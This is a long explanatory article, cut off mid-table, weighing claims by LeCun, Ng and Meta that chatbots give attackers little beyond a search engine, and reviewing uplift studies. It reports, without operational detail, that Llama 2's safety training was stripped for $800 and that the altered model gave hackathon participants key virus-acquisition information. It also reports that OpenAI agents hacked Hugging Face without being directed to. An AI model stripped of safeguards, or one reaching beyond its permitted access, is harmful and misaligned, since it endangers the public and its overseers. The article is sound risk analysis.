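# Do chatbots help attackers more than a search engine does? The views of Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Meta

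## The claim, who made it and what it is measured against

Large language models (LLMs), which most people use as chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on text and can answer questions and write text or code. Since 2023, politicians, companies and researchers have argued over whether these systems could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers. Prominent sceptics include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; Andrew Ng, one of the field's best-known teachers; and Meta, which owns Facebook. They argue that a chatbot gives a would-be attacker little that a web search does not, and that fear of misuse is a poor reason to stop companies from releasing models openly.

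### Help compared with what?

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it. This definition doesn't specify what the person has instead of the model. In a harmless example, someone asks a chatbot how to remove limescale from a kettle, and its suggestion of vinegar and water works. The chatbot has helped that person compared with having nothing to consult, but not compared with finding the same advice in the first result from a search engine.

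The search engine user in this example represents the search baseline, a comparison group or standard in which people have the ordinary internet but no LLM. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what existing tools already make possible. A model can therefore give accurate and alarming answers and still have a marginal risk close to zero.

People who worry about AI also accept that chatbots should be judged by how much risk they add to what is already available. In June 2023, researchers at MIT found that chatbots could help users get information about biological weapons, and critics objected that the same information was in textbooks or online. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the objection fair in its *AI Safety Newsletter #33* and took it as a reason to focus on marginal risk.

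However, the baseline can mean that the information exists somewhere online, that a search finds it quickly, or that a particular person could find it, recognise it as correct and act on it. These differ most for a novice, someone without training in the relevant field, who may not know what to search for or which of several conflicting pages to believe. A chatbot could add a good deal to what a particular person could find and use, even if it adds nothing to what exists online.

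The comparison with a search engine matters more when a company releases a model with open weights, because no one can recall the model afterward. An LLM's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A company that keeps the weights private can add trained refusals, filters or monitoring later if it finds that people are misusing the model. It mostly loses that option once it releases the weights, because users can train the refusals away and run the model without monitoring.

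Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but within days the full model had leaked online. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained to Zuckerberg that it was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

Meta and LeCun usually say "open source" where "open weights" would be more exact. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, objected in July 2023 that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricts its use, as Entrepreneur noted in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. Meta also did not release the training data. Neither point matters much for the misuse question, since an attacker needs only the weights.

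### The parties and their stakes

LeCun founded Facebook's AI research lab in 2013 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and a professor at New York University, according to the biographical note to LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions*.

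LeCun's support for open models predates AMI Labs and extends beyond it. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said at the 2026 VivaTech conference that Meta's leaders debated weekly whether to open Llama 2, and that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued hard for release until Zuckerberg agreed. LeCun thinks a few companies controlling everyone's AI assistants would be a worse danger than misuse. He also has a professional interest in a low estimate of what LLMs can do. AMI Labs grew out of his work on "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and he presents it as a way to leapfrog LLMs, which he says offer no path to human-level intelligence.

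Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and later served as chief scientist of Baidu's AI group. He also co-founded Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, which sell online courses, and teaches at Stanford, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). He has less at stake in any one model than in the developers who build with models. DeepLearning.AI trains those developers, who have more to work with when weights are free, and publishes his letters in its newsletter opposing laws he believes would suppress open source.

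Meta makes the Llama models, and its reasons for giving them away are partly commercial. LeCun explained them on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Meta earns its money from advertising and business customers, and it has to build the models for its own services anyway. Outside developers then improve them, and if someone builds a useful application, Meta can buy it. Zuckerberg has also cited his frustration with building products on Apple's platform under Apple's rules. By 2026 the company's position had changed. French Tech Journal described Meta as having "clammed up", with Chinese labs now leading in open models.

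Their opponents have interests too. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and lose customers to free competitors. LeCun accuses companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". These interests explain why the rather technical question of whether a chatbot beats a search engine turned into a fight over who may release which models, but they don't affect the answer.

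### How the dispute became public

Congress heard the contrary claim first, in July 2023, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that certain steps in making bioweapons involve knowledge "that can't be found on Google or in textbooks", and that the AI tools of the day could fill in some of them. Amodei added that AI could not yet help to build a weapon and called this a "medium-term" risk, according to The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). His claim was about marginal risk, measured against search.

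About seven weeks later, on September 13, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting between more than 20 technology executives and advocates and most of the Senate. Tristan Harris spoke there. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group best known for criticising social media companies. Harris said his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 in a few hours for $800, and that the model had then answered prompts with instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone can find that information on the internet. This account comes from a Washington Post report, reprinted in the Press Herald, that cites two anonymous sources. Meta declined to comment.

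Harris's half of the exchange is better documented, because he and his colleague Aza Raskin discussed criticising Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg in a podcast episode by Harris, Barcay and Raskin, *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*. Accounts of Zuckerberg's reply differ. Two senators who were present recalled him saying that a guide to making anthrax was on YouTube. They also recalled Harris answering that no such guides come up there, and that they would not match the model's level of detail and guidance if they did. Politico published a different version in March 2024, which Benzinga retold in *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*. In that version, Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search and the room laughed.

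It matters whether Zuckerberg only said the information was online or actually produced it. The safer reading is that he only said it, because the Post's account dates from the time of the meeting, while the Google story surfaced six months later and Benzinga's retelling is partly machine-written. Nobody in any of these versions compared the model's answer with a search result to see which was more accurate or complete.

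Harris had evidence that an open model's safeguards can be removed cheaply, and Zuckerberg is not reported to have disputed this. But Harris had not shown that Llama 2's instructions would work. If Amodei was right that the AI of that summer could not yet help build a weapon, the instructions were probably poor, since Llama 2 was weaker than the best closed models. Zuckerberg replied that the information was available, which did not address Harris's point about usable guidance.

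By November, a White House executive order on AI had called for guardrails against its use to engineer dangerous biological materials. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that people repeatedly cited the bioweapon scenario as a reason for caution about open models. She judged that there was not yet enough evidence that LLMs raised the risk, especially compared with a search engine. She also quoted Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific had spent more than 150 hours probing Anthropic's chatbot Claude for harmful biological information. Casagrande was worried by the results and found the models "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science. Anthropic would not discuss the detailed findings, so outsiders could not tell how much of that capability went beyond what a search engine offers.

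### Zuckerberg's 2024 criterion

In July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg put the comparison in writing in a public letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Most of the letter argues for openness. In passages that Fortune (2025) quoted, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" and argued that it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. On misuse, he proposed starting with whether a model can facilitate more harm than the information a quick search turns up.

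Zuckerberg's standard is more demanding than the retort at the Senate forum. It includes the word "quickly", and a fact buried in an obscure journal may be public without being quick to find. He also compared harm, whereas the retort compared information, so a model that only rearranged public facts could still fail his test if the rearrangement let somebody do more damage. He didn't specify who is searching, how long they have, or how much extra harm would be too much, and anyone who wants to run the test has to settle those points first.

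LeCun had used a different baseline a few months earlier. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that an LLM does not help with designing or building a biological or chemical weapon if you already have a search engine and a library, and that the greater ease of getting the information "doesn't really help you". A search engine and a library, with no time limit, offer much more than a quick search does. If a model saved someone three weeks of reading, that might count against it by Zuckerberg's criterion but would not by LeCun's.

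LeCun also predicted in that interview that search engines would turn into dialogue systems. To the extent that they do, experimenters will have to make special arrangements to give people internet access without an LLM.

### Three claims that travel together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating the following statements as one:

1. Present models add little to what a search already gives.
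2. Future models will add little too.
3. Releasing models with open weights is therefore safe.

Experiments can test the statement about present models, but the results apply only to the models tested, so the experiments have to be repeated when better ones appear. The forecast needs an argument about what LLMs can and cannot become. The conclusion about release needs more support than either, because nobody can recall the weights. Even a model that gives attackers no extra help on the day of release has to stay harmless after strangers have retrained it and connected it to tools that did not exist when its maker tested it. Someone can also expect some harm from open release and still favour it because they think the benefits are larger.

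LeCun has made the claim about present models without qualification. In an interview published in February 2024, he told TIME that current systems repeat roughly what was in their public training data, "which means you can get it from Google", but that "future systems are a different story." In the podcast interview he said that building a weapon takes real-world expertise that the LLM "is not going to help you with", and he did not limit this to current models. In 2026 he was still describing LLMs as a means of spreading knowledge rather than generating it. He seems to think that some future kind of AI may give attackers real help but that LLMs will not.

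He argues for open release on the grounds that it speeds up progress for everyone, "so that the bad guys always trail behind". This argument does not depend on models being harmless, and he conceded to Fast Company Middle East in 2023 that giving Llama 2 away carried a risk of abuse. An experiment that found large uplift would therefore refute what he says about present models, but not his argument for open release.

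Ng has made a broader version of the claim about the present. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to the Senate forum series, has the phrase "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in its title and compares AI to electricity, a technology with too many uses to list. He does not claim that the future will look the same. In his 2026 letter *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, he welcomed the US government's attention to cybersecurity and wrote that "this time round, there is actually a legitimate risk", in contrast to what he regards as science-fiction stories about extinction. He expects new harmful uses to keep appearing, along with far more beneficial ones. His conclusion is more about regulation than the safety of any particular release. He objects to holding companies unreasonably liable when other people misuse their models, and thinks that no regulation is often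 better than too much.

Meta has come closest to drawing the conclusion about release. In his prepared remarks for the 2023 forum, published as *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg called open release the responsible approach "based on where the technology is now". He also said that Meta were "not zealots" and would reconsider if systems came close to superintelligence, so the company never committed to the forecast.

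One of his reasons was that Meta could build safeguards into its models and work with cloud providers that add further filters to the versions "most people will actually use". That fairly describes how ordinary customers use Llama, but an attacker can download the weights and avoid the cloud provider's filters. Harris said that removing the built-in safeguards had cost his team $800. For attackers willing to do this, Meta's case for release rested mainly on the claim that the model without its safeguards offered little more than a search engine.

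## The arguments of LeCun and Ng, and the replies

LeCun and Ng both think that most of the difficulty of a biological attack lies in things a chatbot can't explain. Ng also proposes a way to quantify the risk, and both men suspect AI companies of spreading fear to hold back open competitors. Their argument is weaker for hacking, because a model can do much of the work itself.

### Instructions and laboratory work

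In a post on November 2, 2023, LeCun conceded that an LLM might "save you a bit of time" compared with a search engine, then asked, "do you know how to do the hard lab work that's required?" DailyAI (2024) presented the post as criticism of an October 2023 report by RAND, an American think tank, on AI and biological attacks, although the post does not mention RAND.

In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview four months later, LeCun compared weapons with rocket engines. He said he could give a team of 50 experienced engineers precise instructions for building an engine, and they would still blow up a dozen before one worked. The instructions leave out practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, made a similar point to Matsakis. She said that people who forecast what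 a technology will do overlook the difficulties its users face.

LeCun also said that nobody, "not even countries", had used bioweapons, because countries cannot protect their own populations from them. This is wrong, since Japan used them in China during the Second World War. The deterrent he describes is also weaker for a terrorist, who may have no population to protect.

His other argument is that LLMs mostly rework public text. In a post from autumn 2023, preserved in a collection on the AI-hosting site Hugging Face, he described a continuum between reasoning and approximate retrieval and put LLMs "largely on the retrieval side". He still held this view in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun said that LLMs are good at storing knowledge and "regurgitating it at the right time", and that the dangers of cyberattacks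 and bioweapon recipes are "very widely overstated". But he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks LLMs can invent a little because a computer can check the result. This exception weakens his case for dismissing the cyber danger, because attacks on software consist largely of code and an attacker can often check an attack by running it.

The essay *Propaganda or Science* states the sceptics' case about biology more carefully. An LLM adds danger only if people can't easily get the same information elsewhere and the lack of that information is a significant part of what stops them. The rocket engine example supports LeCun on the second condition but has no bearing on the first.

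People who disagree with LeCun reply that a chatbot can coach as well as retrieve information. If someone's bread keeps collapsing, rereading the recipe won't help much, but a chatbot can ask about the oven and the yeast and suggest what to change. Coaching can help in the same way with some laboratory skills, such as choosing a method or working out why a result looks wrong, but others are manual and take practice. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, disputes that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier, on the grounds that models can put into words much of what a technical project needs. Only experiments can show how much coaching helps a novice in the laboratory.

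LeCun's argument also applies better to novices than to trained people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how one of its writers, who has a PhD in neuroscience, could not understand an entry in a database of protein structures. Claude could explain the terms, but using the information would have taken the writer an exhausting amount of effort. A biologist who has laboratory skills and lacks one specialism might get more from such explanations than a novice who lacks nearly everything. But trained people are also better at searching, so their gain from a chatbot could be smaller when compared with using a search engine than when compared with having neither.

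### Olympic medals and Amdahl's law

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng illustrates the point about laboratory work by comparing it to winning an Olympic medal. ChatGPT will give sensible advice on how to win one, such as finding a good coach and training hard, but winning remains very difficult. Most of the biologists he consulted seemed to think that making a bioweapon would be hard even with AI.

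That may well be true, but marginal risk depends on how much easier the task becomes, and a task can become five times easier and still be hard. The comparison also favors Ng's side in one respect. Medals are scarce because each athlete has to beat others who also have coaches, while an attacker doesn't have to beat other attackers.

Ng was more precise the week after the forum, in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023). He wrote that he was sure generative AI would save a bioweapon builder some effort, "just like a web search engine or text processor would", but he doubted it would have a large effect on the whole process, from planning to attack. He based this doubt on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a tool speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor *s*, the job takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time. When *p* is 10%, the job takes at least 90%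 of its original time, however fast the tool is.

This argument is sound for someone who would have finished the job anyway, only later. It works less well for someone who would have got stuck, because a step that may take only 1% of the total time can still prevent them from finishing.

If models turned out to expose specialised procedures that were not publicly known, or that search engines had been tuned to hide, Ng saw a case for keeping that material out of training data. He also wanted companies that manufacture biological organisms to screen their customers more rigorously. These substantial concessions make his position on biology easier to test than LeCun's.

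### Multiplying the steps

Ng thinks people overestimate rare catastrophes because vivid images come easily to mind. He proposes listing the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimating the probability of each and multiplying them. He demonstrated this on a scenario in which an AI system takes over and wipes out humanity within 100 years. He gave less than 1 in 1,000 for a leading system going rogue, less than 1 in 100 for other AI systems failing to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 for it gaining the means to kill everyone. Multiplied together, these give a probability of less than 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and gave no figure for bioweapons, so this is not his estimate of that risk.

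An invented example shows how the method applies to uplift. Suppose an attack needs four steps and an attacker has a 10% chance at each:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If a chatbot raises one of those chances to 50%, the overall chance of success becomes 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The attacker still almost always fails. Both sides can therefore describe the change accurately, whether as a fivefold increase in the danger or as an added 4 chances in 10,000.

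The example also shows that Ng's two arguments lead to different conclusions. By Amdahl's law, help with a step that takes 10% of the effort hardly matters. But if the total risk is found by multiplying the chances of getting through each step, help with one step raises the total risk in the same proportion as it raises the chance of getting through that step, regardless of how much effort the step takes. For a novice who would otherwise fail, the multiplication is the better guide.

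But multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is the chance of passing a step for someone who has already passed the earlier ones. Suppose one would-be attacker in ten has the skill for all four steps and the other nine can't do any of them. The success rate at each step across the whole group is 10%, and multiplying those rates gives 1 in 10,000, but the true chance for a random member of the group is 1 in 10. Real cases will be less extreme, but someone who has one of the skills is generally more likely to have the others.

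A chatbot can also help with several steps at once. If it raises all four chances in the first example from 10% to 20%, the overall chance of success rises sixteenfold, to 1 in 625.

The overall risk also depends on how many people try. If 1,000 attackers each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 10%. At 1 in 2,000 each, it would be about 39%. A thousand serious attempts is probably far too high an estimate for biological weapons, though not for hacking, and easier tools might tempt more people to try. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Ten independent routes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, give a combined chance of nearly 1 in 1,000, and an attacker will look for the easiest route.

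The method is still useful. To use it, people have to say which step they think AI changes, which much of this debate leaves out. It also shows where protection would help. Cutting the probability of any one step in the chain from 10% to 1% cuts the total tenfold, and Ng wanted rules that "choke off paths to this outcome". But a low total based on guesses isn't reassuring, because if each of the three estimates in Ng's takeover example were ten times too low, the total would be a thousand times too low.

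Ng also proposed an early-warning sign. He argued that before AI lets a poorly funded terrorist create dangerous organisms, it will probably let rich pharmaceutical companies produce many new cures quickly and cheaply. This is plausible for designing new organisms, where money and expertise matter a lot. But medicines, unlike weapons, have to be safe and pass years of trials, so the cures could arrive after the danger. Promising drug candidates in the laboratory would be an earlier sign. Even so, a boom in drug design would give little warning about a chatbot that helped someone reproduce an existing organism.

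### Motors, models and SB 1047

Ng does not want governments to regulate models, even if the risk is real. He distinguishes a technology, which has many uses, from an application, which has a particular one. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car is an application. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run machinery in a weapons laboratory. Ng would therefore regulate biological products and weapons, not motors. He thinks rules based on the computing power used to train a model make the same mistake as rules based on horsepower.

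In 2024 Ng used this argument against SB 1047, a California bill that required safety assessments of large models and a way to shut them down. His June letter in The Batch (2024), DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, focused on liability. The bill could have made developers liable if someone used their model to cause harm above a threshold, such as $500 million in damage. Ng said that no developer could guarantee that this wouldn't happen, and that such a law would especially stifle open-source developers. He wrote that if motor makers were liable for every misuse of a motor, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

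The motor comparison works best when a company builds the application that the public uses. Regulators can hold the maker of a hospital chatbot to account, for example. But someone who downloads a model to plan an attack is both the application's developer and its only user, and planning the attack is already illegal. The last decision made by someone regulators could hold to account was the release of the weights. Ng's proposal to regulate applications more strictly as they reach more people doesn't help much either, because an attacker needs only one copy.

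Ng wrote in his letter that for open models "there's no known defense" against retraining that removes their safeguards, and that people also trick closed models into harmful answers. He took this to show that a developer cannot reasonably be held liable for misuse. His opponents can take it as a reason to find out what a model can do before releasing it. The two conclusions are compatible, because a law could require testing without making developers liable for every later crime. Much of the quarrel over SB 1047 was about where to draw the line between requiring testing and imposing liability.

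### Who gains from the fear

In his Senate statement, Ng accused large companies of promoting fear so that licensing and reporting rules would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He added that non-profits raise money from such fears and that individuals earn speaking fees. He repeated the charge against big AI companies in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a 2026 letter.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign that ran with almost no human oversight. When Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that companies have shaped to suit themselves, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory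 capture* reports that LeCun also accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get rid of open models.

Some security professionals were also unimpressed by the report. One consultant complained in The Stack that it contained no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that other defenders could use to recognise the same attacker. This omission is a good reason to want more evidence from Anthropic, but neither it nor Anthropic's commercial interest in closed models is evidence that the campaign did not happen.

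LeCun returned to the subject on November 22, 2026, in response to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress. He wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" since GPT-2, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). In February 2019, when Amodei was its vice president of research, OpenAI at first released only a reduced version of GPT-2, citing the danger of mass deception. Researchers at Cornell later tested how credible the model's output was, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a smaller version already available. GPT-2 is therefore a fair example of exaggerated alarm, but it is seven years older than the models now in dispute.

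Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models. Amodei argued in the 2023 testimony that a company loses control of a model once it releases the weights. LeCun can accept that and still favour release, because he fears concentrated control of AI more than misuse. He likens restrictions to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press. A law with demanding enough safety tests could also effectively ban open models, whatever its supporters intended.

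Fear has not always helped Anthropic. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. LeCun objected, even though the ban hurt the company he accuses. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). A Lawfare columnist advised Anthropic to stop talking about how dangerous its models are, because governments do not want a "cyber apocalypse".

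In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, Ng listed several incentives for alarmism but conceded that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments on substance "ultimately carry the most weight".

### Hacking and the defender's advantage

Ng's 2023 statement was optimistic about cyber risk. He argued that if AI makes software flaws easier to find, defenders have the advantage because they can fix them. Open-source software is often very secure because anyone can inspect it for flaws. The one realistic danger he saw was that a nation state with advanced AI might attack a target without comparable AI, such as a regional bank. LeCun took the same general view that autumn, posting that if AI can help the bad guys, "it can also help the good guys".

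Neither argument relies on comparing chatbots with search engines, and that comparison doesn't suit hacking well. A search engine can't find a flaw that nobody has discovered or break into a network for its user. A model that can do either gives attackers a different kind of help from faster access to existing information.

Anthropic announced such a model in April 2026. It said that Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities across major operating systems and browsers, and it restricted access to selected organisations. LeCun said "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", as quoted in NewsX's *Mythos drama* (2026). According to Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, he was replying to Aisle, an AI security company that had claimed smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of the same analysis. If Aisle was right, Mythos was less special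 than Anthropic suggested. But Aisle's claim compares LLMs with each other, not with a search engine. Nor is it reassuring, since it would mean that more people already had the ability.

LeCun was just as relaxed after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July without anyone directing them to. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he blamed "leaky" test environments and called such incidents "totally preventable". Better containment may well prevent such accidents, but it would not stop a person from deliberately using a capable agent to attack someone else's systems.

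Ng took Mythos more seriously. It was the main reason he acknowledged a "legitimate risk" in his June 2026 letter in The Batch, where he called Mythos a significant step forward in finding vulnerabilities automatically. He still expected defenders to win, "eventually!", but wanted to shorten the period in which attackers could exploit flaws that defenders had not had the resources to find and fix. He therefore accepted a new White House executive order as a reasonable compromise. The order stepped up defensive work and set up a voluntary framework for AI companies to share their most advanced models with the government. He had the same worry about the regional bank in 2023, but he now thought the danger real enough to justify government action on frontier models.

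Whether defenders win depends a good deal on who looks for flaws first. Suppose researchers use AI to audit software that many websites rely on and find a serious flaw. If they report it privately and the software's maker has a fix ready before anyone else notices, the defenders win, as Ng expects. If others learn of the flaw before the fix is released, website operators have to protect their sites before attackers, who may have the same AI, exploit it.

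An attacker who ran the same audit would find a way into all those sites and would not announce it. Even when defenders find a flaw first, a fix protects only the sites whose operators install it. This is the same problem as with Ng's regional bank, on a much larger scale.

Open weights further complicate Ng's argument. They would help the regional bank by giving it the same tool as its attacker, but both would get it on the same day. Restricted access, like Anthropic's for Mythos, can give defenders a head start. Ng does not draw that conclusion, though he has a reason to, since he wants to shorten the dangerous period. The head start may be brief. Lawfare's columnist thought it somewhat likely that open-weight models would match Mythos 5 within a year or two.

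## Experiments that compare chatbot users with search users

Researchers can test the sceptics' claim by giving people a task and comparing the results of those who can use a chatbot and the internet with the results of those who have only the internet. Meta published two such studies of its Llama 3 models in July 2024, when it released the largest of them. It found no statistically significant uplift in either study, meaning that chance could easily have produced the differences it saw.

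### Meta's Llama 3 studies

In the chemical and biological study, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. Some teams had only the internet. Others also had Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant papers. Specialists scored the plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy and likelihood of success. Teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher, and Meta judged that releasing the models posed a low risk.

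This is close to the test Zuckerberg proposed in his public letter that month, but outsiders can't judge how reliable the result is because Meta did not give the number of teams, their scores or a margin of error. Meta said a preliminary study had shown that the sample was big enough, but did not say how small an effect it could detect.

Meta also did not say whether the model kept its safety training. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta seems to have tested only the version it had trained to avoid dangerous behaviour, though this is an inference from Meta's report that Meta has not confirmed. If so, the study partly measured how often Llama 3 refused to help, and attackers can remove that training from an open model. Meta did have a version without safety training, which Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) used in *CYBERSECEVAL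 3* to test how persuasively Llama 3 could write phishing messages.

Wan's team also ran the cyber uplift study, with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the other half had technical jobs but no security expertise. Each spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge using search engines but no LLM, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty using both search engines and Llama 3. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

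Everyone did the hour without Llama 3 first, so some of the novices' 22% gain may have come from practice and not from the model. Letting half the volunteers start with the model would have cancelled out this effect. Other problems could have hidden a benefit. Some volunteers had to rush because their second hour ran into a scheduled meeting, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that, because of these problems and the variation in individual results, they could detect only large effects. The study is decent evidence that Llama 3 did not transform anyone's hacking ability, but a gain about as large as the novices' could be real.

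They also let Llama 3 attack a test computer with known vulnerabilities on its own. In 85 runs, it was good at simple reconnaissance but failed every time it tried to exploit a vulnerability. They did not try more elaborate prompting or retraining, which they thought might have worked better. Llama 3's largest version is now more than two years old, and its failures are weak evidence about current models, such as those behind the Hugging Face hack.

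### RAND, OpenAI and the demonstrations

Two other planning studies, which used older models, also found no significant uplift. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes both. RAND randomly assigned 45 people, with varying knowledge of biology and LLMs, to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates.

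*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND's participants worked in 15 teams using models from summer 2023, and that the comparison gave a p-value of 0.64. If the LLM made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one RAND saw would occur about 64% of the time, which is not the same as a 64% chance that the LLM made no difference.

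Peppin and colleagues, some of whom worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, concluded at the end of 2024 that the LLMs of the time posed no immediate biological risk. That was a fair reading of the controlled studies then available. But GPT-4 and the models RAND tested are now more than three years old.

Some of the most alarming evidence comes from two exercises that had no comparison group using only a search engine. In the June 2023 MIT exercise, three groups of students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. At a hackathon later that year, participants typed openly malicious requests into Llama 2 and into a version from which the organisers had removed the safeguards. The original mostly refused, while the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information they would need to obtain a dangerous virus.

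As with the MIT exercise, critics replied that the information was already online. They also pointed out that when participants got stuck, the organisers questioned the model themselves to see whether it could have given the answer, which a novice would not have known how to do. One organiser answered that they thought Llama 2 probably did beat a search engine, but that this was not the paper's central claim. The organiser was worried about future models that would make fewer mistakes, and suggested that a controlled study like RAND's could help settle the comparison with search.

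The hackathon therefore supports Harris's point about removing safeguards, but it didn't measure the marginal risk because it had no search baseline. The chatbot transcripts that The New York Times reported in 2026 also lacked one. They can show that a chatbot gave a worrying answer, but not how far someone with a search engine would have got.

### How many people a study needs

The controlled studies have the opposite weakness, because small ones can easily miss a real effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose that 5% of people succeed at a task with a search engine and 10% succeed with a chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many people in each group:

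(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. The middle bracket reflects how much results vary by chance, and the last one is the difference the researchers want to detect. Even with 860 people in total, they would miss the doubling one time in five. With 40 people in each group, they would expect two successes in one group and four in the other, and a couple of lucky or unlucky people could erase that difference.

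Studies that score plans on a scale can use fewer people than studies that count successes and failures, so the figure of 430 doesn't apply directly to RAND or OpenAI. But 15 teams is still very few, so a finding of "no significant uplift" could mean there was no uplift or quite a lot.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested LeCun's claim that laboratory work is the real obstacle, which planning studies can't do. They gave 153 novices in a Massachusetts laboratory 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using harmless materials. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions.

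The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 used the internet with LLMs blocked, including the AI summaries in search results.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% intervals for these rates, calculated with Wilson's method, are about 2% to 13% and 3% to 14%. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with LLMs cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by about two and a half, or having any effect in between.

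The interval is so wide because the work was much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

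More people made partial progress, so the results for individual tasks are more informative. The table gives the share of each group that reached a preset halfway milestone and the difference in full success between the groups, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with LLMs | Full success, LLM group minus internet group |
|---|---|---|---|
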